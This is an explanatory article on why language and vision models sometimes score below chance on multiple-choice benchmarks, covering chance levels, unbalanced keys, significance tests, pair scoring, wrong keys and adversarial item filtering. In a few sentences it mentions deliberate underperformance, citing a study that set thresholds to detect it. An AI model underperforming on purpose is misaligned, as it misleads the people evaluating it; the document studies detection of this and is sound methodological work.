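# Below-chance scores in language and vision models: systematic bias and random failure

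## Forced-choice tests and the chance level

In a forced-choice test, each item offers a fixed set of options and the respondent must choose one. Schools and hearing clinics use this format, and so do many benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that researchers use to compare AI models. These models include language models, which read and write text, and vision-language models, which also take in images. Forced-choice tests are easy to mark, and any score can be compared with the chance level, which is the expected score of a respondent whose choices carry no information about the right answers. The chance level is normally 50% with two options and 25% with four.

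Some models score below the chance level by more than bad luck can explain, although a weak model should score near that level and a better one above it. Such a model would do better by choosing at random. It may tend to choose a particular wrong answer, or to choose a certain position or word when the right answers happen to lie elsewhere. It may also be deliberately avoiding the right answers, or the test may have a fault. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing exactly what the chance level is on the test in question, which is less obvious than it seems.

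### Items, keys and distractors

Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* contains 1,000 two-option questions about cause and effect. In one, a man has broken his toe, and the respondent must choose whether the more likely cause is that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. The hammer is the key, meaning the option scored as correct, and the sock is a distractor, meaning any option scored as wrong. The sock is a reasonable distractor because socks and toes go together, so a respondent who matches words by association and ignores causes has some reason to choose it.

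*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an image-based test called FlipSet. In one item, a photograph shows a card with "81" printed on it and a plush monkey sitting on the far side of the card. The question is what the monkey sees. The correct answer is "18", which is "81" rotated 180 degrees. The three distractors are "81" (the string as the camera sees it), "78" (which looks a bit like the correct answer) and "87" (meant as an unrelated option). The distractor a model chooses therefore gives some information about how it went wrong.

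A forced-choice test requires an answer to every item. An experimenter can tell a person who says "I don't know" to guess, but a model may refuse or reply with nonsense, which scores nothing. If a model does this on a share r of the items and guesses on the rest, its expected score is (1 − r)/k, where k is the number of options. On a two-option test, failing to answer a fifth of the items would therefore lower the expected score from 50% to 40%. Wang and colleagues counted such replies separately and found that they made up 1.57% of the answers.

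### Deriving the chance level

Suppose that every item has k options, and that a respondent picks position j with probability p_j whatever the item is about. These probabilities sum to 1, since the respondent has to pick something. Suppose also that the test is balanced, meaning that the key falls equally often in each position and under each label. Then the key is in position j on 1/k of the items. The respondent scores when the choice and the key land in the same place, and because the choice does not depend on the key, this happens at position j with probability p_j × 1/k. Adding up over all positions gives:

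expected score = p_1/k + p_2/k + … + p_k/k = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k)/k = 1/k

When the correct answers are split evenly between two options, a model's preference for one of them doesn't change its expected score. A model that always answers "A" has the same expected score as one that tosses a coin, whether the coin is fair or heavily loaded. Only the spread of scores differs. If A is correct on 50 of 100 items, the model that always answers "A" scores exactly 50 every time, while one that tosses a fair coin averages 50 and usually lands a few points to either side.

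A balanced test, which presents the options equally often in each order, keeps a preference for one position from affecting the score, but it also hides that preference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) gives the example of an exam candidate who always ticks the first option without looking at the questions. If half the papers list the two options in reverse order, the candidate chooses each option exactly 50% of the time, and the examiner may mistake the habit for an even-handed view. Won and colleagues found the same effect when they gave Claude Opus 4.8 a dilemma with no right answer forty times, reversing the two options in half the runs. The model answered "B" every time, so its choices were split evenly between the two options and it appeared undecided.

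The figure 1/k is also correct only if every item has the same number of options. Where the number varies, the chance level is the average of 1/k over the items. Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025) calculated a chance level of 28% for the multiple-choice questions in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*. Mathstral 7B, one of the models they tested, scored 21.94%, about six points below chance. Wrongly assuming a chance level of 25% would make the shortfall appear to be only about three points.

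Marking schemes can also change the chance level. In Vietnam's school-leaving examination, some questions consist of four true/false statements, and the marks for getting none, one, two, three or all four right are 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a candidate who tosses a coin for each statement can expect 0.306 marks per question. For whole exams, which include other question types, it calculates that pure guessing earns between 19.75% of the marks in mathematics and 27.25% in subjects such as history.

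### When the key is unbalanced

Now drop the assumption of balance, and let q_j be the share of items whose key is in position j. The expected score of a respondent who ignores the content becomes:

expected score = p_1 × q_1 + p_2 × q_2 + … + p_k × q_k

A respondent who always answers A scores the share of items whose correct answer is A. If that share is 10% on a four-option test, the respondent scores 10%, which could be mistaken for a serious failure when compared with 25% but reflects only a habit of choosing A. If the other three positions share the remaining correct answers equally, always answering B scores 30%, which could be mistaken for slight competence. A respondent who guesses evenly among the four options still expects 25%, regardless of how the correct answers are distributed. The chance level is therefore 1/k, where k is the number of options, if either the correct answers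 or the guesses are evenly distributed. When both are uneven, the expected score can differ from 1/k, and models often guess unevenly.

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (Malik, Devan and Mehra, 2026) reports a below-chance score from a small language model compressed by restricting most of its weights to three values. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, the compressed model scored 22.97%, about two points below the chance level of 25%. Random guessing with equal odds for each option would almost never score that low over 14,042 questions. The model answered "A" on 13,852 of them, so its score was close to the share of MMLU questions whose correct answer is A.

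Two other results from Malik and colleagues show how arbitrary it can be whether a biased model scores above or below chance. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the compressed model gave the same answer every time and scored 62.7%, because that answer is correct for 62.7% of the items. On WSC, a two-option test of what a pronoun refers to, the more common answer is correct for 63.5% of the items. The model scored 36.5%, exactly what it would get by always giving the rarer answer. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the model understands passages fairly well but systematically misinterprets pronouns, when always giving one answer on each test would produce both scores.

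To correct for an uneven answer key after the fact, one can compute accuracy separately for the items with each correct answer and then average the results. "Always A" gets 100% on the items whose correct answer is A and 0% on all others, so its average is 1/k again, however uneven the answer key. Malik and colleagues use the usual name for this measure, balanced accuracy. They counted a task as evidence of ability only if the model beat chance on this measure and also beat the score of the best constant answer, each by two standard errors.

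Unbalanced keys are common and can arise unintentionally. Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias*, checked several hundred polls from online classes in India and found that "False" was the right answer to 54.6% of the true/false questions. Always answering "False" would score 54.6%, and always answering "True" would score 45.4%. The students chose "True" 59.5% of the time on average. If they had answered blindly at that rate, the formula above would give an expected score of 0.595 × 0.454 + 0.405 × 0.546, or about 49.1%. This is less than a percentage point below 50% because the students' preference for "True" and the imbalance in the key are both mild. The effect would be much larger for a model that gives one answer 98.6% of the time.

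Shuffling the options balances the positions of the correct answers only on average, so a respondent who always gives the same letter can still score above or below chance. In *ViSTA* (2026), which tests a model on questions about patients' clinical measurements, the options were in random order and each category had 200 questions, but giving one letter throughout a category still scored anywhere from 21.0% to 30.5%. Guaranteeing such a respondent exactly 25% requires placing the correct answers deliberately, as *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark on antibody targets, did. FlipSet balances the positions by repeating each item in 12 counterbalanced orders.

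A fixed answer pattern can also beat chance on official examinations. Nguyen and colleagues answered every four-statement question in 20 of the Vietnamese exam papers with true-true-false-false, without reading the questions. This earned between 11.07% and 24.25% of a paper's total marks, and on 18 of the 20 papers it beat the 12.25% expected from random guessing on the same questions.

On an unbalanced test, "chance" is a range. A respondent who ignores the content can expect any score from the smallest share q_j to the largest, depending on which positions it prefers. A below-chance score therefore rules out every fixed preference among positions only if it is clearly below the smallest share, which means well under 36.5% on WSC and well under 45.4% on the classroom polls.

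### Three respondents

*MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, uses chance-adjusted accuracy, which is the proportion correct minus the chance level, divided by 1 minus the chance level. The result is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for a score at the chance level and negative for anything lower. On a balanced test of 100 two-option items, where the chance level is 0.5, respondents who score 80, 50 and 20 have chance-adjusted accuracies of 0.6, 0 and −0.6.

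| Score out of 100 | Chance-adjusted accuracy | Score after switching every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | −0.6 | 80 |

The respondent who scored 80 presumably knows a fair amount. The one who scored 50 may be guessing, giving the same answer every time, or alternating; we can't tell which from the score alone. The score of 20 is harder to explain. Random guessing would produce a score of 20 or lower less than once in a billion attempts, and a fixed preference for one position can't explain it either, because the test is balanced. Reversing every one of this respondent's answers would give a score of 80, so the original answers contain as much information about the key as those of the respondent who scored 80. Something in the respondent must therefore be tracking the content of the items but leading to the wrong answers.

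A respondent can score below chance without knowing the right answer. On FlipSet, a respondent who copies the string off the card scores 0 in all 12 orders and needs no idea of what the monkey sees. The derivation of the chance level doesn't cover this respondent, because it assumes that choices ignore the content, and copying depends on what the card says.

Wrong answers also reveal less about the correct ones as options are added. With four options, a wrong answer rules out only one of them. Someone who knew that a respondent was always wrong, and guessed among the other three options, would score 33%, which is better than 25% but far from perfect. The range below chance also shrinks, from 50 points on a two-option test to 25 on a four-option test and 10 on the ten-option items of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that Cacioli (2026) used in *Below-Chance Blindness* to study deliberate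 underperformance.

### Where the question arose

The reasoning comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on the physical stimulus. Gustav Fechner and others held that two sensations must differ by some minimum amount before a person can tell them apart. Peirce and Jastrow, in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), saw that if this were true, an observer forced to say which of two pressures is greater should be wrong as often as right when the difference is below the minimum. They tested this on themselves, using a modified post-office scale that pressed on one man's fingertip while the other, behind a screen, either added a small weight and then removed it or did the reverse. The subject had to say which had happened and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

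Peirce had to answer even when he had zero confidence. Of his 706 such judgements, 62% were right, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only guess below some threshold.

Their design was already balanced. The order of the weights followed the colours in a shuffled pack of cards, with 25 red and 25 black cards for every 50 trials. But they found that Jastrow had, without meaning to, fallen into the habit of counting how often each order had come up and answering accordingly. Exact balance helps a respondent who remembers earlier items guess later ones, though a model that gets each item in a fresh conversation cannot exploit this.

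Peirce and Jastrow were looking for scores above chance. Interest in scores below chance came later, partly from clinics that use symptom validity tests, which are easy forced-choice tests for detecting feigned impairment. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) explain in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that these tests assume real impairment produces chance scores, while feigning tends to produce lower ones. Developmental psychologists also found below-chance scores in young children, who have no motive to feign. When asked what someone on the other side of a scene can see, or where someone with a false belief will look for a toy, young children often answer consistently from what they themselves see or know instead of guessing. Jean Piaget, whom Wang and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their monkey and card, called outgrowing the visual form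 of this error "the elimination of egocentrism".

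## When a score is reliably below chance

A model that guesses at random is very unlikely to score as low as 20 out of 100 on a balanced two-option test. Most reported below-chance scores are much closer to chance and could be bad luck. Some also come from tests that would give almost any model a low score because of how they award credit or which items they include. It makes sense to check for both before asking what the model is doing wrong.

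### The binomial test

Suppose that a respondent guesses on n independent items and has probability p of getting each one right. The probability of getting exactly i right is:

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i items out of n. The one-sided exact binomial test adds up these probabilities from i = 0 to the observed score to get the probability that guessing would produce a score that low or lower. By convention, a score is significantly below chance if this probability is under 5%.

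On 100 two-option items, the probability of getting 41 or fewer correct by guessing is 0.044, and the probability of getting 42 or fewer is 0.067, so 41 is the highest score significantly below chance at the 5% level. If an unusually high score would have been of equal interest, a two-sided test is appropriate, which counts both extremes and lowers the cut-off to 39. The 0.044 is the probability that a guessing model would score 41 or lower, not the probability that a model with such a score was guessing.

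| Independent items | Highest significant score, two options | Highest significant score, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 (25%) | 1 (5%) |
| 50 | 18 (36%) | 7 (14%) |
| 100 | 41 (41%) | 17 (17%) |
| 500 | 231 (46.2%) | 108 (21.6%) |

These cut-offs assume a balanced key. On an unbalanced test, p has to be the smallest share of correct answers in any position.

On a short test with many options per item, even a score of zero may not be significantly below chance. On 20 ten-option items, a guesser gets everything wrong 12% of the time, and it takes 29 such items before a score of zero is significant. On a very long test, even a small shortfall can be significant. A score of 49.1% on 10,000 two-option items is significantly below chance, but a difference of less than a percentage point is rarely interesting. A report should therefore also give an interval for the model's true score.

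The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly near zero, where many of the most striking scores lie. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it has zero width when a model gets every item wrong, as if the true score were certain to be zero. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 1, or a Bayesian equivalent. For a score of 2 out of 28, the usual interval runs from −2% to 17%, and the Wilson interval from 2% to 23%.

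### Repeated versions of the same item

The binomial test requires independent items, which many benchmarks don't have. FlipSet, for example, presents 28 four-option items in 12 option orders each, for a total of 336 trials. A score of 70 (20.8%) would be significantly below chance if those trials were independent.

A model might instead settle on one option for each item, for reasons unrelated to the key, and pick it in all 12 orders. It would then get either all 12 versions of an item right or all 12 wrong, so its score would depend on only 28 independent outcomes. The probability of getting 2 or fewer of the 28 items right is then 0.017, and the probability of 3 or fewer is 0.055, so only a score of 2 items (7.1%) or fewer is significant at the 5% level. For scores slightly above that, significance depends heavily on which assumption is used. A model guessing independently on 336 trials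 would score 14.3% or lower less than once in 100,000 attempts, but a model that sticks to its choices would score that low about one time in seven.

Real models usually fall somewhere between the two extremes. A standard way to allow for this is the design effect, a formula from survey sampling that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark on cultural values, applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

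Here m is the number of versions of each item and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on versions of the same item. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With 12 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 6.5, so the 336 trials are equivalent to about 52 independent ones, and the cut-off is about 15%. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only 160.

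In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured how much this matters on existing benchmarks by computing clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups of related questions. MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in several languages, making 2,500 in total. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, the standard error tripled, so 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

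Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula also fails on small datasets. With only 28 items, it is safer to average each item's results over its 12 versions and analyse the 28 averages, or to use the strict cut-off of 2 items.

Repeated runs of a model on the same items do not provide independent evidence. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a test in two Cameroonian language varieties, trained and tested its models with three random seeds on the same 114 items. It tested each run separately and noted that agreement between the runs shows consistency, not independent replication.

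### Many models and subtasks

If 20 models all guess on a test of 100 two-option items, there is a 60% chance that at least one will score 41 or lower. A paper that reported only the lowest score, with its binomial probability, would make this chance result look like a real effect.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 models the threshold becomes 0.25%, and the cut-off on 100 items drops from 41 to 35. Holm's procedure applies the same threshold to the lowest probability and slightly looser ones to the others. Both methods work only if researchers count every test they ran, including those they left out of the paper. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies its corrections across all the comparisons.

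Cacioli divided a 1% significance threshold across 12 combinations of model and subject when testing for deliberate underperformance, so each combination needed a p-value of 0.083% or lower. With 500 ten-option items, that means scoring about 6% or lower. Cacioli also registered the rule before collecting any data and required at least three of the 12 combinations to meet the threshold.

The runs in *CamSpokenNLI* show how misleading a single result can be. In one condition, the model had to judge the relation between two sentences but saw only one of them. With three possible answers, guessing would get 38 out of 114 right on average. Runs with three different seeds scored 42, 51 and 38. The score of 51 has a binomial probability of 0.007 and would look convincing on its own, but the other two are at or near chance. A single low score can mislead in the same way.

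*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to check whether the lowest score holds up. Its benchmark, NEST, consists of questions about short videos of young children and their caregivers. Huynh and colleagues tested 15 models on nine multiple-choice subtasks in one private part of NEST, which gave 135 scores. The lowest came from InternVL3.5-4B, a small vision-language model, which correctly answered 17.3% of 346 four-option questions about what a person was doing at a given moment.

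Taken alone, that score has a binomial probability of about 0.0004, which narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00037 for 135 scores. The evidence is also weaker because the 346 questions come from only 156 clips. But the same model scored 23.0% on 2,328 questions of the same kind in the public part of the benchmark. If the questions were independent, a guesser would do that badly between 1% and 2% of the time. The model therefore probably has a small real shortfall of about two points. The shortfall appeared to be nearly eight points on the private part because the lowest of many scores usually reflects some bad luck that won't recur on new items.

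One possible cause is that another model wrote most of the wrong options to be plausible. In a different NEST subtask, each question had one wrong option written by a person and two written by a model. Huynh and colleagues found that the model-written options accounted for 77.9% of the errors, compared with the 66.7% expected if all three were equally likely to be chosen.

Different models also tend to fail on the same items. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 exam questions that all 60 models it tested got wrong. When dozens of models score below chance on the same small set of items, the items themselves may be responsible, and the scores are not independent evidence.

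### Scoring by pairs

Some benchmarks give credit only if a model gets several related items right. This changes the chance level, sometimes in unexpected ways. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, collected 400 groups of two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model gives a similarity score to each of the four combinations of image and caption, which leads to three measures:

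- The text score gives credit if the right caption beats the wrong one for both images.
- The image score gives credit if the right image beats the wrong one for both captions.
- The group score gives credit only if the model earns both of the others.

A model that assigns random similarities has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of earning the text score, and the same chance of earning the image score. Its chance of earning the group score is 1/6, or 16.7%, because the two correct combinations must have the two highest of the four similarities, and there are six equally likely pairs that could rank highest. The chance is not 1/16, even though the group score involves four comparisons, because the comparisons all use the same four similarities and so aren't independent.

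*TimeBlind*, a video benchmark, also has two-by-two groups, with two questions about each of two videos. Its chance level differs from Winoground's because the model gives four separate answers, and guessing gets all four right 1/16 of the time (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A group score of 10% would therefore be below chance on Winoground but above chance on TimeBlind.

Pair scoring also heavily penalizes constant answers. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, a set of 150 pairs of images that look different to people but that a common image encoder represents as nearly identical. A typical question is whether a dog is facing left or right. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair. If the correct answers differ within each pair, a model that always says "left" gets half of the individual questions right but no complete pairs, so it scores 0%, while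 random guessing would score 25%. In early 2024, all the models tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. That result alone doesn't show whether they favored wrong answers or gave the same answer to both images.

If a model gets a share a of the individual items right, the share of pairs in which it gets both items right can be anywhere from 2a − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to a. A model could therefore get 62% of the items right and still score below 25% on pairs. Li and colleagues report that four models got between 55% and 61% of the individual TimeBlind items right but scored below 25% on pairs that ask the same question about two different videos. One of them, Keye-VL-1.5, scored 55.6% on individual items and 17.5% on these pairs. If its successes had been independent, it would have got about 31% of the pairs right. The gap suggests that it often repeated its answer when the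 video changed. It scored 26.5% on pairs that ask different questions about the same video, where repeating an answer across videos does not guarantee an error. *NaturalBench* (2024) found that image models also scored lower on pairs that share a question than on pairs that share an image.

A similar effect probably explains some below-chance results on Winoground. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) tested CLIP and two versions of SigLIP 2, models that measure how well an image matches a caption. Chance is 25% both for choosing captions and for choosing images. The models scored between 31% and 39% on captions, but only between 11% and 17% on images. Random guessing would almost never score that low on 400 groups. If a model represents two captions with the same words almost identically, it will choose the same image for both, so it gets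 one right and one wrong and receives no credit.

*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) argues that the group score underestimates what models can do. It proposes giving credit if the two correct combinations have a higher total similarity than the two incorrect ones. Under this rule, SigLIP-B16's score on Winoground rose from 10.25% to 67%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 69.75% to 91.38%.

The new rule is easier because it assumes that each caption belongs to a different image, and its chance level is 50%. Chance-adjusted accuracy, which allows a fairer comparison, rose from −0.08 to 0.34 for SigLIP-B16 and from 0.64 to 0.83 for GPT-4.1. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the higher chance level, but SigLIP-B16's similarities did contain information about the right pairing, even though its group score was below chance.

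The chance level for pairs can also depend on how the guesser is assumed to answer. Some tasks in *VLM2-Bench* (2025) pair a true/false statement with its negation. The benchmark puts the chance level at 50%, which is correct for a guesser who always gives opposite answers to the two. A guesser who tosses a coin for each statement gets 25% of the pairs right, and one who answers "true" every time gets none. A model that scored 35% would therefore be below chance if the level is 50% but above it if the level is 25%. Reporting accuracy on individual items alongside the pair score, as *ESC* (2026) does for MMVP, makes such cases easier to interpret.

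### Unusable answers and wrong keys

Unusable answers can push even a model that guesses at random below 1/k. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues asked models to name the main object in a photograph by choosing from a list of 1,000 categories. Depending on the model, between 0.9% and 26.8% of the answers were not on the list, and such answers are usually marked wrong.

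LLaVA-OneVision, the model with the highest rate of off-list answers, scored 43.4% when those answers were marked wrong. Its score rose to 52.7% when Kisel and colleagues replaced each off-list answer with the listed category closest in meaning. A guesser who gave unusable answers 26.8% of the time would score about 37 on 100 two-option items, well under the cut-off of 41. Kisel and colleagues saw no off-list answers when they gave the models only four choices, so unusable answers on short lists are more likely to be refusals, empty replies or answers that the marking software can't read.

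The simplest check is to compute the score twice, once leaving refusals out and once counting them as wrong. Cacioli left them out of the main analysis and reached the same conclusion after counting them as wrong. Leaving refusals out can also bias the score, because a model may refuse some kinds of item more often than others.

Wrong keys have a different effect. If a share w of the keys on a two-option test are wrong, a respondent whose true accuracy is a can expect:

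expected score = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × w

On two-choice questions, a guesser scores 50% on average, however many answer keys are wrong. A respondent who is always right scores 1 − w, where w is the fraction of keys that are wrong. Wrong keys therefore lower the scores of able models but not of guessers. An able model would score below chance only if more than half of the keys were wrong, which is hard to imagine for a whole benchmark but possible for a small subset of it.

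Some benchmarks do have many errors in their answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult questions, and found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or made no physical sense. These questions called for written answers, but multiple-choice keys can contain the same mistakes.

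Ambiguous questions can have the same effect as wrong answer keys. All 60 models failed 15 software-testing questions, most of which ask for the "best" or most appropriate answer. One asks for a typical input device guaranteed to comply with gaming devices, and the options are a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. If the models all choose the same defensible answer but the examiners intended a different one, every model scores zero on that question.

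Reviewers can look for such items without rereading the whole test. Stronger models succeed more often than weaker ones on a sound item, and a wrong key tends to reverse this pattern. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of item difficulty and model ability to search for likely mistakes. It flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions that experts had already checked in two rounds.

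### Items kept because a model failed them

Benchmark designers often want difficult items, and an obvious way to find them is to keep those that an existing model gets wrong. That model can then score far below chance on the benchmark even if it was only guessing.

A model that guesses on 1,000 two-option items gets about 500 wrong. If the designers keep only those 500, the model's score on the new test is 0, and the binomial test would reject guessing with overwhelming confidence. But the score is 0 only because of how the designers chose the items. If the model guesses again on the same 500, it should get about 250 right. A model that got the items wrong for a systematic reason, such as ignoring a particular word, would get them wrong again.

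If some errors are systematic and others random, a second run on the items the model got wrong can also help estimate the share of each. If the model repeats its error every time on a share s of these items and guesses between two answers on the rest, its expected score on the second run is (1 − s)/2. A score of 30% would suggest that about 40% of the original errors were systematic.

The second run must differ from the first in some way, however. Many researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. The model then always gives its most probable answer, so it will normally repeat all of its errors, including arbitrary ones. Reordering the options avoids this, but the results depend on how researchers reorder them. The table shows the expected results for four kinds of respondent on 500 two-option items that they got wrong the first time.

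| Respondent | Same order again | Options swapped on every item |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin each time | about 50% | about 50% |
| Gives an arbitrary but fixed answer to each exact wording | 0% | about 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 0% | 100% |
| Always chooses the same wrong content | 0% | 0% |

Swapping the options on every item raises the score of the respondent who always answers "A" from 0% to 100%, because the original selection kept only items whose correct answer was B. This makes the habit obvious, whereas swapping the options on a random half of the items would bring the score to about 50% and hide it.

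A temperature of zero can also create a low score without any filtering. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 49% on every two-option item. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it scores about 49%. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the other option and scores 0%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this can change the expected score.

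Benchmark creators often filter out questions that models answer correctly. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, question writers could submit a question with a written answer only if every model in a panel got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. Models still scored slightly above zero in later tests, which *Humanity's Last Exam* attributes to randomness and to guessing on the multiple-choice questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) analyses a subset of 2,561 questions about images that none of its models had answered correctly without seeing the image. It notes that accuracy without the image is zero on this subset by construction.

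*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on which model was used to filter the questions. The paper sought to build a set of legal multiple-choice questions that a model couldn't answer from the options alone. Filtering continued until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% without seeing the questions, which would be below chance on a four-option test. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items under the same condition. The options therefore still revealed many of the answers, and Haiku's low score was mainly a result of the filtering.

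*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studied AFLite, an algorithm that repeatedly removes the items that simple classifiers get right using features learned by a chosen model. In most cases, AFLite removed more than half of a dataset in the first round. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) summarises research in which filtering against one model moved other models' scores towards chance, and a model fell in the rankings when the filter used its own pretrained base. Related models share some of their errors, so a filter that used only one of them can also put the others at a disadvantage.

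An apparent error may recur on a second run because the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 two-option items have the wrong key, and that a strong model answers 95% of all the items correctly. It will fail about 49 of the 980 sound items, and it will be marked wrong on about 19 of the other 20 for giving the right answer. If a designer keeps only the items marked wrong, about 28% of them will have wrong keys, compared with 2% of the original set. The model will be marked wrong on those items again however often the designer reorders the options, so the designer needs to check the keys as well as rerun the model.

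### Below-chance cross-validation

Classifiers can also score below chance for purely statistical reasons. Researchers often use cross-validation, in which they train a classifier on part of a dataset and test it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every example has been tested. Suppose a dataset has 50 true statements and 50 false ones, the data contain no useful information, and the classifier predicts whichever label is more common in its training set. If the researchers hold out one statement at a time, removing a true statement leaves 49 true and 50 false, so the classifier predicts "false". Removing a false statement makes it predict "true", so it gets all 100 statements wrong.

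Milder versions of this can occur whenever the dataset is small and balanced, because holding out more examples of one label leaves fewer for training. The binomial test is unsuitable here because the predictions depend on one another. A permutation test is better. Researchers shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole procedure after each shuffle, and compare the real score with the scores from the shuffled data.

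## Random failure and systematic failure

Once researchers have ruled out bad luck, the scoring rule and faulty items, a below-chance score must come from how the model chooses its answers. Wrong choices have three common sources. The model may guess, choosing independently each time with equal odds for every option. It may have a response bias, a preference for a position, a label or a word such as "yes" regardless of the item's content. Or it may follow a lure, a distractor that a habit or shortcut leads it to favor, as it might favor the sock in the question about the broken toe.

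Guessing produces random failure, in which errors have no pattern. Response bias and lures produce systematic failure, in which errors follow a rule and so recur on the same items or the same kind of option. The table shows the results expected from each source of error acting alone on a balanced test with k options, assuming that the distractors also appear equally often in each position.

| | Guessing | Response bias | Attraction to a lure |
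|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 1/k | 1/k | 0 if the lure always wins |
| Positions of wrong answers | Even | The preferred position | Even |
| Content of wrong answers | Even across distractors | Even across distractors | The lure |
| Repeated runs, same order | Answers vary | Answers repeat | Answers repeat |
| Reordered options | Answers vary | Same position, new content | Same content, new position |

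Reordering the options separates all three, so it is the most useful single check, but it has two limits. It does not reveal a preference for the word "yes", because that preference follows the word wherever it appears on the list. A model that answers correctly also keeps choosing the same content, so a stable choice shows only that the choice depends on content.

### When lures push a score below chance

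Most real models mix these behaviours. Suppose a model knows the answer on a share a of the items, follows a lure on a share s, and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is:

expected score = a + (1 − a − s)/k

This is below 1/k only if s is greater than (k − 1) × a. To score below chance on a two-option test, the model must follow lures on more items than it knows. The number must be more than three times as many on a four-option test and more than nine times as many on a ten-option test. A model that knows a few answers can therefore make many systematic errors without scoring below chance, as these examples with 100 four-option items show.

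| Knows | Follows a lure | Guesses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 25 |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 15 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 42.5 |

Guessing cannot produce a score reliably below chance, so on a sound, balanced test such a score is evidence of systematic failure. But a model that makes systematic errors can also score at chance or well above it, and the first two rows of the table have the same expected score.

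The wrong answers do differ between those two rows. The pure guesser should make about 25 of its 75 errors on each distractor. The other model should make 45 errors by guessing, about 15 on each distractor, and 30 by following the lure. If each item has one lure, lures should account for 45 of its 75 errors, or 60%, compared with 33% for the pure guesser.

A model that deliberately avoids the right answer can also score below chance, but it need not favour any particular distractor. Evidence for a lure therefore has to come from which wrong answers the model picks.

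### Measuring the concentration of errors

Teachers face a similar problem when a class does badly on a question, since the students may share a misconception or may just be guessing. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, propose measuring the entropy of the wrong answers, which is higher the more evenly they spread. If p_i is the share of the wrong answers that went to distractor i, then:

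H = −(p_1 × log₂ p_1 + p_2 × log₂ p_2 + …)

D′ = 2^H

D′ is the effective number of distractors in use. It equals 1 if every wrong answer is the same, and D, the actual number of distractors, if the wrong answers are spread evenly among them. Dividing D′ by D makes questions with different numbers of options comparable.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 students answer a question with four options, and the correct answer is A. In each group, 25 students get it right.

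| | A (key) | B | C | D | H | D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.58 | 3.00 |
| Group 2 | 25 | 69 | 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 1.40 |

Both groups score exactly at chance. Group 1's answers look like guesses, whereas almost all of Group 2's errors fall on B.

An older measure comes from Bao and Redish, two physics education researchers who developed concentration analysis. Their concentration deviation, Γ, uses squared shares instead of logarithms:

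Γ = (√(p_1² + p_2² + …) − 1/√D) / (1 − 1/√D)

It runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete agreement. It is 0 for Group 1 and 0.81 for Group 2.

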